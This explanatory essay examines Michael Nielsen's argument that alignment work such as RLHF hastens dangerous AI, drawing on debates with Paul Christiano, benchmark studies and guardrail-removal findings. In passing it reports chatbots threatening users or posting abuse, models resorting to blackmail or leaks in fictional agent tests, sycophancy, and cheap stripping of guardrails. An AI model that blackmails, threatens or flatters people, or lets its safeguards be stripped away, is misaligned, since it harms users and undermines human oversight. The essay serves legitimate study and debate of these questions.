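# Michael Nielsen's argument that AI alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities

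## The 2023 essay and why it holds that superintelligence is dangerous

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended. Many people who do it fear that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and they hope their work will prevent one. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shares this fear but doubts that alignment work will prevent a catastrophe. He argues that practical alignment work makes AI systems more useful and so speeds up the development of dangerous ones, while other people can easily undo the safety it provides.

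Nielsen made his name in quantum computing. *Projects timeline*, a catalogue of his work, lists a 1998 doctorate and the standard graduate textbook on the subject, written with Isaac Chuang. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that he concentrated on AI between 2011 and 2015, wrote a book about neural networks and attended the founding meeting of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He then stopped working on neural networks because he suspected that the long-run effects "might well be terrible". He therefore knows the field and its people well, and he had this worry long before he wrote down the argument in the 2023 essay.

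Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) limits this to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already near the best possible performance, as they are in noughts and crosses. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also uses the term for events that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions, since those might set off something worse.

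Capabilities are whatever an AI system can do, whether helpful or harmful. Guardrails are trained or added restrictions that make a model refuse harmful requests. A common way to train them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated higher. RLHF counts as practical alignment work because engineers do it on real systems and can see whether it succeeded. Nielsen contrasts it with much early writing on ASI, which was abstract and philosophical and where he thinks it is easier to fool oneself.

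The essay is a dialogue in which Nielsen answers objections from an imagined questioner. He calls it an idealised distillation of many real conversations. He had set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about ASI, but it took months. He first tried writing a conventional essay, but gave it up because he felt that essays and papers imply more confidence than most discussion of the subject warrants. The acknowledgements name more than thirty people, including both worriers and sceptics, and he expects many of them to disagree with him.

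Nielsen believes that people can build ASI and probably will within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down intervenes. He believes the existential risk is large enough to take very seriously, though he thinks nobody should expect a conclusive argument for or against it.

### Two claims about dual use

Nielsen argues that human understanding as a whole is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine, materials science and computing, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons. He thinks deep theories almost inevitably have both good and bad consequences, because they make the world easier to change in general, and nobody can learn only the good consequences. ASI would speed up understanding, and therefore both the benefits and the harms that come from it.

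In 2026 Nielsen added some of the reasoning, observing that whoever learns to control a system well enough to improve an outcome can very often use the same control to make it worse. In a footnote he conceded that this rule of thumb does not fit nuclear weapons neatly, since they depend on a qualitative change (the runaway chain reaction) and not on using the same control in the opposite direction. He also wrote there that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question about the structure of reality. This concession is important because dual use shows that benefits and dangers come from the same source, but not that the dangers outweigh the benefits.

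Nielsen acknowledges that the benefits of powerful technologies have so far outweighed the harms, and that people have been very good at developing controls for them. He expects worse from ASI because new threats would arrive in parallel, on a much shorter timescale, and within reach of individuals and small groups. Software also copies easily, so anyone who can make one artificial genius can make many, and some of them will work for people with bad intentions. These dangers don't require a machine that rebels. Nielsen wishes that people worried less about malevolent ASI and more about misuse, because if a rogue system could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient system could probably do great damage with it too.

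Nielsen's claim about alignment techniques is separate from his claim that deep understanding is dangerous, though "dual use" describes both. He argues that methods such as RLHF, developed for safety, also make AI systems more capable and more attractive to buyers. That is a claim about engineering and markets, and it could be false even if every deep theory in physics made some weapon possible. If deep understanding were harmless, alignment work that hastened ASI would be good news. The conclusion that such work may do harm therefore needs both the claim about alignment techniques, to establish that ASI comes sooner, and the claim about deep understanding, to explain why sooner is worse.

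### Recipes for ruin

To make the danger more definite, Nielsen asks the reader to set AI aside and imagine an all-knowing oracle. The reader asks the oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could follow to build a device that destroys the world, without alarming anyone. Nielsen calls such a procedure a recipe for ruin. The question is about what is physically possible with present technology.

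Many people find the idea absurd, and one argument for their view is quite good. Nielsen illustrates it with ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. According to the argument, if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed in the oceans by now. Nielsen replies that only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, so the argument is little guide to what someone who understood water deeply could design. He adds that something a little like ice-nine appeared about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria began to release oxygen, which very probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

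The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a closely related idea in 2019. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

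- states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally;
- no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more exposed to such scenarios, and warned against relying too much on governance.

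In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, written three months after the first essay, Nielsen (2023) says he had worked out the idea of recipes for ruin largely before he read Bostrom. He had once thought that the laws of physics and the current level of technology settled whether such recipes exist, but he now calls that too simple because the answer also depends on accidents of history. For example, a pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that has immunity.

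Nielsen uses the oracle to split a muddled question in two. When people discuss ASI, someone usually credits it with godlike powers and someone else answers that it could never do that. Nielsen first asks whether a recipe for ruin exists, which physicists and biologists can consider without any opinion about AI. He then asks whether an ASI could find it. Even if a recipe exists, an ASI might fall vastly short of omniscience and fail to find it. Nielsen's intuition is to be "extremely concerned" on both counts.

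Nielsen has little evidence that recipes for ruin exist, as he more or less admits. He has talked informally with many imaginative scientists he knows, and quite a few of them find such recipes plausible, but he notes that a compelling story can be false. The better evidence is past surprises such as fire, superconductivity and nuclear fission, which would all have sounded ludicrous beforehand. These are a reason to doubt anyone who confidently rules such recipes out, but they give little indication of how likely the recipes are. Yet by 2026 Nielsen was calling their discovery "very likely".

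If ASI arrives, safety from this danger depends on at least one of four hopes, and Nielsen doubts each of them. The first is that no recipe for ruin exists, but the history of surprises is a reason not to rely on that. The second is that recipes exist but ASIs cannot work them out, though he expects ASI to be very good at this sort of discovery. The third is that guardrails will keep people from learning the recipes, but he thinks guardrails are easy to remove, and they would have to work on every ASI that anyone ever builds. The fourth is that nobody will have both the wish and the means to use a recipe. In response, he asks the reader to imagine mass destruction being as easy to buy as a gun and ammunition from Walmart. Even his optimistic version of that world involves surveillance and harsh dictatorship. In 2025 Nielsen added that groups have long tried to bring about an apocalypse, that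 most were fortunately not very competent, and that ASI could supply the competence.

Any one of the four hopes would be enough, which weakens the argument more than the list suggests. If, purely for illustration, each hope had an even chance of failing once the ones before it had failed, all four would fail one time in sixteen. Someone could therefore doubt every hope and still think ruin by this route fairly unlikely, although one in sixteen would be an appalling risk to everyone's life. Nielsen gives no figures himself. He declines to give a "probability of doom" and thinks the concept is badly misleading, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He also presents recipes for ruin as one of several ways to think about the danger.

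### What could stand in the way of discovery

The hope that ASIs will fail to find such recipes depends on how far intelligence alone can speed up science. Nielsen sees three barriers. One is intellectual, since some things are hard to think of, even for an ASI. He mentions problems, such as mathematical proofs, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Another is resources, since some discoveries need expensive equipment. Physicists had to build a huge particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson, though cleverness did get them better detectors.

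Nielsen is most interested in the experimental barrier. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still could not work out that human bodies use DNA without observing them, because this depends on how evolution happened to go. Observation is also needed wherever accidents of history shape the thing under study, as in medicine, psychology or climate science.

ASI should therefore excel at discovering what accurate theories already imply. People have occasionally done this. Physicists predicted Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of very cold matter, from theory alone, and public-key cryptography came from existing ideas about computation. Nielsen expects that current theories imply many more such phenomena and that ASI will find them.

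Mathematics is the purest case, since it works from definitions and axioms and requires no observation. A hard test of the prediction came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes the hypothesis as an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for more than 160 years. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after several independent checkers had confirmed that it is valid and proves the right statement.

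This strongly supports Nielsen's view of exact theories, and it came before any system met the definition of ASI. It also lowers the intellectual barrier to finding proofs, where he had thought even an ASI might struggle. People still did some of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes in which Alpöge guided Claude over months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Torres also notes that the checks do not explain the proof. Experts know it is correct but do not yet understand it. Nielsen had raised a similar possibility in 2023, when he wondered whether AI systems for protein design were already finding principles unknown to the people who built them.

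Money matters less predictably. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents and "millions of dollars" on one problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from that summer, puts the cost of finding solutions to ten lesser-known problems at about $2,000 in all.

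The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 also leave the more alarming part of Nielsen's prediction untested. OpenAI's model proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning, as Scientific American explains, that they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November. Both proofs take the equations as given. Nielsen had used the same equations to pose a different problem, whether anyone could derive them from the quantum theory of the particles that make up a fluid. To his knowledge, nobody had. An AI system that could make that kind of step, from an underlying theory to a new law at a larger scale, would bear out this part of his prediction.

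They also leave the experimental barrier unchanged. The essay's only comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, challenged this barrier. The commenter asked why an ASI should only reprocess existing data, and argued that people would use such tools to build robots that build more robots, until billions of them were repeatedly running whichever experiments promised the most knowledge for the cost. If cheap routes to doomsday exist, the commenter warned, this process could find them. The objection makes the danger larger, and Nielsen accepted part of it in 2024. He agreed that robots could gather data far faster than people do, but maintained that they could not remove every bottleneck, because some facts can only be observed over long periods.

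How much protection this gives depends on the kind of recipe. An ASI might find a recipe by thought alone if it follows from well-tested physics. But some recipes depend on contingent facts, as Nielsen's own correction of December 2023 implies for anything involving disease and immunity. Finding those requires observations, which take time and leave traces that other people may notice. Scientists have already published many such observations, however. Nielsen points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and systems like it overtook the best human protein designers by training on widely available public data.

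## How alignment work could bring superintelligence sooner

If an ASI could find recipes for ruin, then whatever brings ASI sooner leaves people less time to prepare. Nielsen argues that practical alignment work brings it sooner by two routes, which need different evidence. The first is commercial. Well-behaved models attract customers, investors and government approval, and the money and talent that follow speed up progress. The second is technical and more direct. Nielsen holds that most concrete alignment work is itself capabilities work, so researchers who set out to make a model safer also make it more able. A technique can contribute by one route and not the other. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people doesn't make the underlying model more capable, but a bank may be more willing to buy the chatbot because of it.

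Nielsen's example of the commercial route is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had taught it to post racist abuse. People can also make ChatGPT do terrible things, but they have to work harder. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen writes, newspapers would still give AI only "minor mentions" on their inside pages. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so there would be no nuclear threat without those systems.

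The comparison shows how a safety device can be a precondition for a danger, but the link is probably weaker for AI. An erratic chatbot still has some uses, unlike a bomb that explodes at random, and its developers can try other ways of improving its behavior. How much any one technique sped up AI therefore depends on how good the alternatives were. People have debated this in most detail for RLHF.

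### The small model that people preferred

RLHF became a commercial method with InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI. They started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text, which often failed to do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

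1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The researchers then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

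The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, who were doing the alignment work, concluded that investing more in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. Their conclusion is a clear statement of the commercial route.

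The same experiment is much weaker evidence for the technical route. Tuning lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some of the original training back in. The tuned model did follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, both of which were rare in the tuning data, but GPT-3 could already do these things with careful prompting. RLHF seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use, which is very valuable to customers but is not the same as making the model more capable.

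The early form of RLHF used to train InstructGPT made the model more obedient, but not especially safe. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent of the time against 41). But in most cases it followed instructions even when the result could do harm, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3.

### How much time did RLHF cost?

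Paul Christiano led some of OpenAI's early work on RLHF and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, he defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He added that holding RLHF back would only have hidden how capable the models were and made progress come later but more abruptly.

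Christiano later added a footnote with numbers, partly in response to Nielsen's reading of the essay. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is a little over three days.

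One critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which seemed to the critic to differ from GPT-3 mainly in being trained with RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free and convenient chat assistant, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. After the two agreed that total AI investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, their disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had sounded. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go disproportionately to companies aiming at general AI and a race between Google and Microsoft might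 follow.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what developers would have done without RLHF. The InstructGPT study provides some evidence on whether imitation works "nearly as well", since it included a model trained only on the contractors' examples. The contractors preferred the full RLHF version to this model in about 73 per cent of comparisons. That is a clear preference, but a much smaller difference than the one between having a product and having none. Commenters also compared two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so RLHF may not explain all of the improvement.

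However, average quality may be the wrong measure, because buyers also care about how badly a model behaves at its worst, as the Tay example suggests. The critic pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic thought the result "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed careless training, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is only suggestive.

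Another objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. He answered that the main effect anyone has in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This answer is sound, but it limits his own defence, because if other people were so close to developing RLHF that the acceleration hardly matters, then the head start for safety research hardly matters either.

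Nielsen admires the essay's integrity but thinks Christiano is "only partially facing up to" the fact that his work will considerably hasten ASI. Neither man has strong evidence about the size of the effect. Nielsen gives no estimate, and Christiano is guessing about his own record. The guesses are a few days for one researcher or a few weeks for one product launch, while Nielsen's argument covers all practical alignment work on all systems. Those contributions could add up to a considerable effect, though others might have made each of them anyway. The exchange supports the claim that a commercial route exists but leaves the size of its effect uncertain, probably between days and months for RLHF.

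### Is alignment work capabilities work?

Nielsen's case for the technical route relies mainly on his acquaintance with the field. Over a decade he met many safety people who talked of "moving" researchers from capabilities into alignment, and he calls this a false dichotomy that has sometimes led to bad funding decisions. The mechanism behind his view is that training a model towards the answers people prefer also trains it towards competence, because people prefer competent answers.

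Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, distrust verbal arguments like this one, whichever conclusion they support, so they measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put the tests on a common scale. They then weighted the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible (the first principal component, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation). Each model's weighted total is its capabilities score. Finally, they compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with how the capabilities score ranked them. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on safety. The researchers count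 anything below 40 per cent as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Hard questions used in oversight research | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
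| Recognising ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | 28.5%; 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round guardrails) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. The researchers warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

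This is good evidence that the two overlap, but a high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores, whereas Nielsen claims that work on safety makes models more capable. The finding supports him only indirectly, because if a team is trying to improve a safety score that rises with capability, the easiest way may be to make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. They argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways of getting better scores on hard questions, and that researchers increasingly use the term for feedback on a model's reasoning steps that improves its mathematics. Of the areas they examined, scalable oversight best fits the technical claim.

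The lower half of the table fits the argument badly. Making a model resist jailbreaks, stop flattering its user or forget how to make a pathogen does not look like general capabilities work, and the last of these removes a capability. The study left out interpretability, which examines what goes on inside a model, because the area had no well-established benchmarks. Understanding how a model works might well help engineers improve it, but the case for this still rests on plausibility rather than evidence.

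In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The figure of "half of safety benchmarks" therefore applies to a particular collection of tests, and a different collection could give a different share.

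Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Scores on two knowledge tests predicted how often a model completed ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but did not consistently predict safety. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 across 40 models. Models with similar knowledge could also behave very differently. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large scored 47 and 44 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, yet their safety scores on harmful multi-step tasks were 0.78 and 0.24 out of 1. The safety test counts a failed attempt as safe, so part of that gap may reflect incompetence. Still, developers can apparently change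 safety without changing capability much. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise reports that safety training reduced vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict.

The claim that "most concrete alignment work is capabilities work" is too strong as a general statement. It fits preference training and much oversight research fairly well but fits guardrails poorly. Nielsen's larger argument still applies to guardrails, because nervous customers and governments want AI that resists jailbreaks. Work on guardrails can therefore speed up AI commercially even when it doesn't do so technically.

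Even where the technical claim holds, alignment researchers are not necessarily a main source of progress, since most capabilities work could still come from elsewhere. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay pointed out that the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) came from Google researchers working on language, not alignment, and that the practice of first training a model on large amounts of text also had nothing to do with alignment.

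### What the distinction is for

When Nielsen's essay reached LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one reader objected that he had misunderstood the distinction between alignment and capabilities. People who draw it, the reader wrote, do not mean that every piece of work is only one or the other. A commenter cited a request by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about ASI. Soares asked people who were advancing capabilities directly and for its own sake to stop. He exempted those who do alignment work and regretfully advance capabilities as a side effect, though he thought some of them balanced the two badly.

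Soares's request assumes that some work is both alignment and capabilities, so it answers the charge that everyone who uses the two words believes in a dichotomy. It answers Nielsen's practical complaint less well. A funder who pays a researcher to move from capabilities into alignment gains little if the researcher keeps doing much the same work under a new label. One commenter raised a similar problem with the request, that nobody reading it would think it applied to them. Nearly any capabilities researcher with a safety motive can claim the request's exemption.

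Another commenter gave an example of how hard the side effects are to foresee. The safety group ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, and OpenAI described the tests when it released the model. The tests did not improve any model, but the description may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals by itself. The commenter thought this had sped up progress by a few weeks at most, since other people were already building similar tools.

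Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, agreed with Nielsen that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In September 2023, the month his essay appeared, she argued against a pause in AI development partly for this reason. Researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, she argued, so halting capabilities would leave alignment researchers with too little to study. She cited the years before GPT-3, when the field had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly produced theory that has held up poorly. A pause might also make later progress more sudden. If the price-performance of chips kept doubling every two and a half years, then after a ten-year pause developers could immediately use hardware with 16 times the performance for the same price.

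Nielsen agrees with much of this, and he also trusts work on real systems more than abstract argument. He and Belrose share the premise that alignment and capabilities advance together. Whether that is a reason to press on or hold back depends on how much danger remains once alignment succeeds. Belrose counted a system as aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, and she thought GPT-4 was already doing well by that standard, but Nielsen is worried about what some operators will want.

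Her inference also depends on the two being harder to separate than the benchmark studies suggest. Researchers could spend a pause working on jailbreaks, flattery and dangerous knowledge, where waiting for more capable models does not seem to help. They could also experiment on GPT-4, which nobody could do before 2020. Her argument is stronger for problems that appear only in more capable systems, because researchers could not observe those by studying GPT-4.

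## Whether the safety gained is worth the time lost

Alignment work that brings ASI sooner could still be worth doing if it made ASI safe enough to justify the lost time. Nielsen thinks the gain in safety is small because it will not last. People can remove the guardrails from a safe system or use the ideas behind it to build another with different guardrails or none.

### Guardrails and the ideas behind them

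Anyone with a copy of a model can usually remove its guardrails for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment, led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which removing them cost only a few hundred dollars. Esvelt's group concluded that once developers openly release a sufficiently capable model, no safeguard will keep its dangerous abilities from spreading.

Nielsen thinks elaborate safety schemes make matters worse. He compares them to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns poisonous if any one is off by more than 1 per cent. Even if the recipe is perfect, nobody should live on the soup when many different kitchens make it.

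People may also remove guardrails for respectable reasons. Nielsen's example from 2026 is Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute. Its makers trained it without data on any viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But gene therapy often relies on viruses that can enter human cells, so companies that want to cure diseases have a commercial reason to undo the precaution.

A company can prevent outsiders from altering its model by keeping it on its own servers, but they can still learn to build their own. Nielsen argues that even if the company that built the first ASI made it perfectly safe, other people would learn how to build one too, and some of them would be careless or would mean something else by "safe", as Vladimir Putin surely would. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because the material for them is scarce, but computing keeps getting cheaper. By 2023 small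 open-source groups could outdo GPT-3, which had taken a large team and a lot of money a few years earlier. In 2025 Nielsen added that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas guardrails depend on agreement about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies are also unlikely to accept the limits that suit a consumer product.

This is a good argument that guardrails will not last, but temporary guardrails might still be worth having. If the first ASI is safe, its owners and their governments could use it to prepare defences before less careful people build their own. How much that helps depends on how long those people take and how long the defences take. Nielsen expects the defences to take longer, since they often need all of society to coordinate, but he doesn't estimate how long either will take.

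Recent cyberattacks give some evidence on both halves of the argument. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers ran AI agents on "cheap, capable open models" or on illegally resold access to commercial models, so keeping a model on company servers did not fully prevent misuse either. Their software began as a safety tool for red teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weak points, and was then used by people with other aims, much as Nielsen would predict.

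The harm was less alarming than the spread. According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new weaknesses and did only what a typical attacker could already do, but faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly. They were also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what they did. But people developed that practice over decades of ordinary hacking, and nobody has had similar experience defending against a recipe for ruin.

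### The alignment dilemma

People who fear ASI can do practical alignment work because they think humanity has no chance of building safe systems without it, or refuse because they think the work hastens an almost certainly bad outcome and improves the odds very little, if at all. Nielsen calls this choice the alignment dilemma, and in 2023 he was "genuinely torn" about it. Refusing would slow learning, because people learn fastest when they can test their ideas on real systems. The dilemma also divides people who ought to be natural collaborators.

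The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the essay that month in his weekly digest of AI news. He found it interesting and well considered, but most of what Nielsen focused on did not seem central to him, and he was more worried about other considerations. The same dilemma came up on a small scale elsewhere in the digest, where he warned applicants to an OpenAI safety team that the job would include work that made OpenAI's models more valuable and attracted investment in them. He said it was therefore "non-obvious" whether a recruit would do good or harm, and told applicants to form their own opinion.

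Mowshowitz also doubted that alignment researchers need the best models. He argued that a method that requires today's best model will probably not be enough for the far more capable ones to come. One reader replied that anyone who believes this should be reporting the progress researchers make on lesser models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of alignment work raises the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points but brings ASI three months closer. If each lost month lowers that chance by 0.5 points, the three months lower it by 1.5, leaving a net gain of 0.5 points. At 1 point per month, the loss is 3 points and the work does net harm of 1 point. The work breaks even at two-thirds of a point per month.

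The earlier guesses that ChatGPT caused one to sixteen weeks of acceleration could easily fall on both sides of such a line. With the same invented gain of 2 points and a loss of 1 point per month, four weeks of acceleration would lose a little under 1 point and sixteen weeks nearly 4. People who disagree only about the size of the acceleration can therefore disagree about whether the work should happen at all.

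The value of an extra month before ASI depends on what people do with it. If nobody is building defences or institutions, a later ASI is not much safer than an earlier one. Nielsen's case for going slower thus relies on other people doing work that he thinks is badly neglected. The value also depends on which month is lost. One LessWrong commenter suggested that capable AI could compress years of alignment research into months or weeks. If that is right, a month just before ASI is worth much more than a month several years earlier, and developers could make up for hastening AI now by pausing briefly later, provided they were willing to pause when continuing was most tempting.

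### Counting paths instead of months

Another LessWrong reader thought the essay was great but the dilemma badly posed. The reader argued that talking about acceleration reduces all of AI research to one number, and that nobody makes a dangerous industry safer by asking for slower GDP growth. The reader preferred to count "paths", meaning findings that are good enough to get a name and that later researchers build on or engineers apply to a real system. One finding can open paths to both alignment and greater capability.

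Let *A* and *C* be the numbers of alignment and capability paths that the field has found so far, and suppose a new line of research would add *a* and *c*. The research improves the total ratio if

(*A* + *a*) / (*C* + *c*) > *A* / *C*.

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term *AC* leaves *aC* > *cA*, or *a*/*c* > *A*/*C*. Research therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than the field's.

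Suppose the field has 10 alignment paths and 100 capability paths, a ratio of 1:10. Research that adds one alignment path and nine capability paths improves the ratio slightly, to 11:109, or about 1:9.9. If it adds eleven capability paths instead, the ratio worsens slightly, to 11:111, or about 1:10.1. The reader guessed that the true ratio is nearer 1:100, and had never seen an alignment proposal that seemed likely to open even ten times as many paths for capabilities as for alignment. On this model, alignment research is almost always worth the risk.

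The reader acknowledged that the model leaves out time, probability and the size of each path, so that a minor trick counts for as much as a breakthrough. The most serious omission is time, because Nielsen worries that ASI will come too soon. The research that adds one alignment path and nine capability paths passes the test, yet it gives developers nine more ways to make AI more capable. The test also becomes more lenient as the ratio gets worse. At 1:100, research could open 99 capability paths for a single alignment path and still pass. That may be sensible if alignment is hopeless without new ideas, but it is reckless if the main danger is that ASI arrives before people are prepared. The model also counts an alignment path in full even if other people will later undo it.

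### Safety that companies pay for

By April 2025 Nielsen had concluded that one more person will nearly always do more good working on something other than alignment. In *ASI existential risk* he describes alignment work as largely safety that the market supplies, because companies pay for it to make their products sell. He argues that people with capital can always find others to do what they want. He suggests that anyone choosing what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences in the rest of society.

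Some readers thought Nielsen was saying that nobody should align ASI. He replied in a postscript that June that alignment is a subsidiary goal. Control over ASI is useful for making it safe, but people can pursue control in ways that damage that larger aim. He compared this to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics and should strengthen them, but who will become a worse swimmer by only lifting weights. Though he said he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong, he concluded that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely.

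The argument from the market doesn't show that individual employees do harm. If a company would have hired somebody else to do the same work, then one employee adds little safety but also little speed, which is a good reason for the employee to find something more useful to do. The charge of doing harm fits better against people who developed a technique before companies wanted it, or against alignment researchers as a group.

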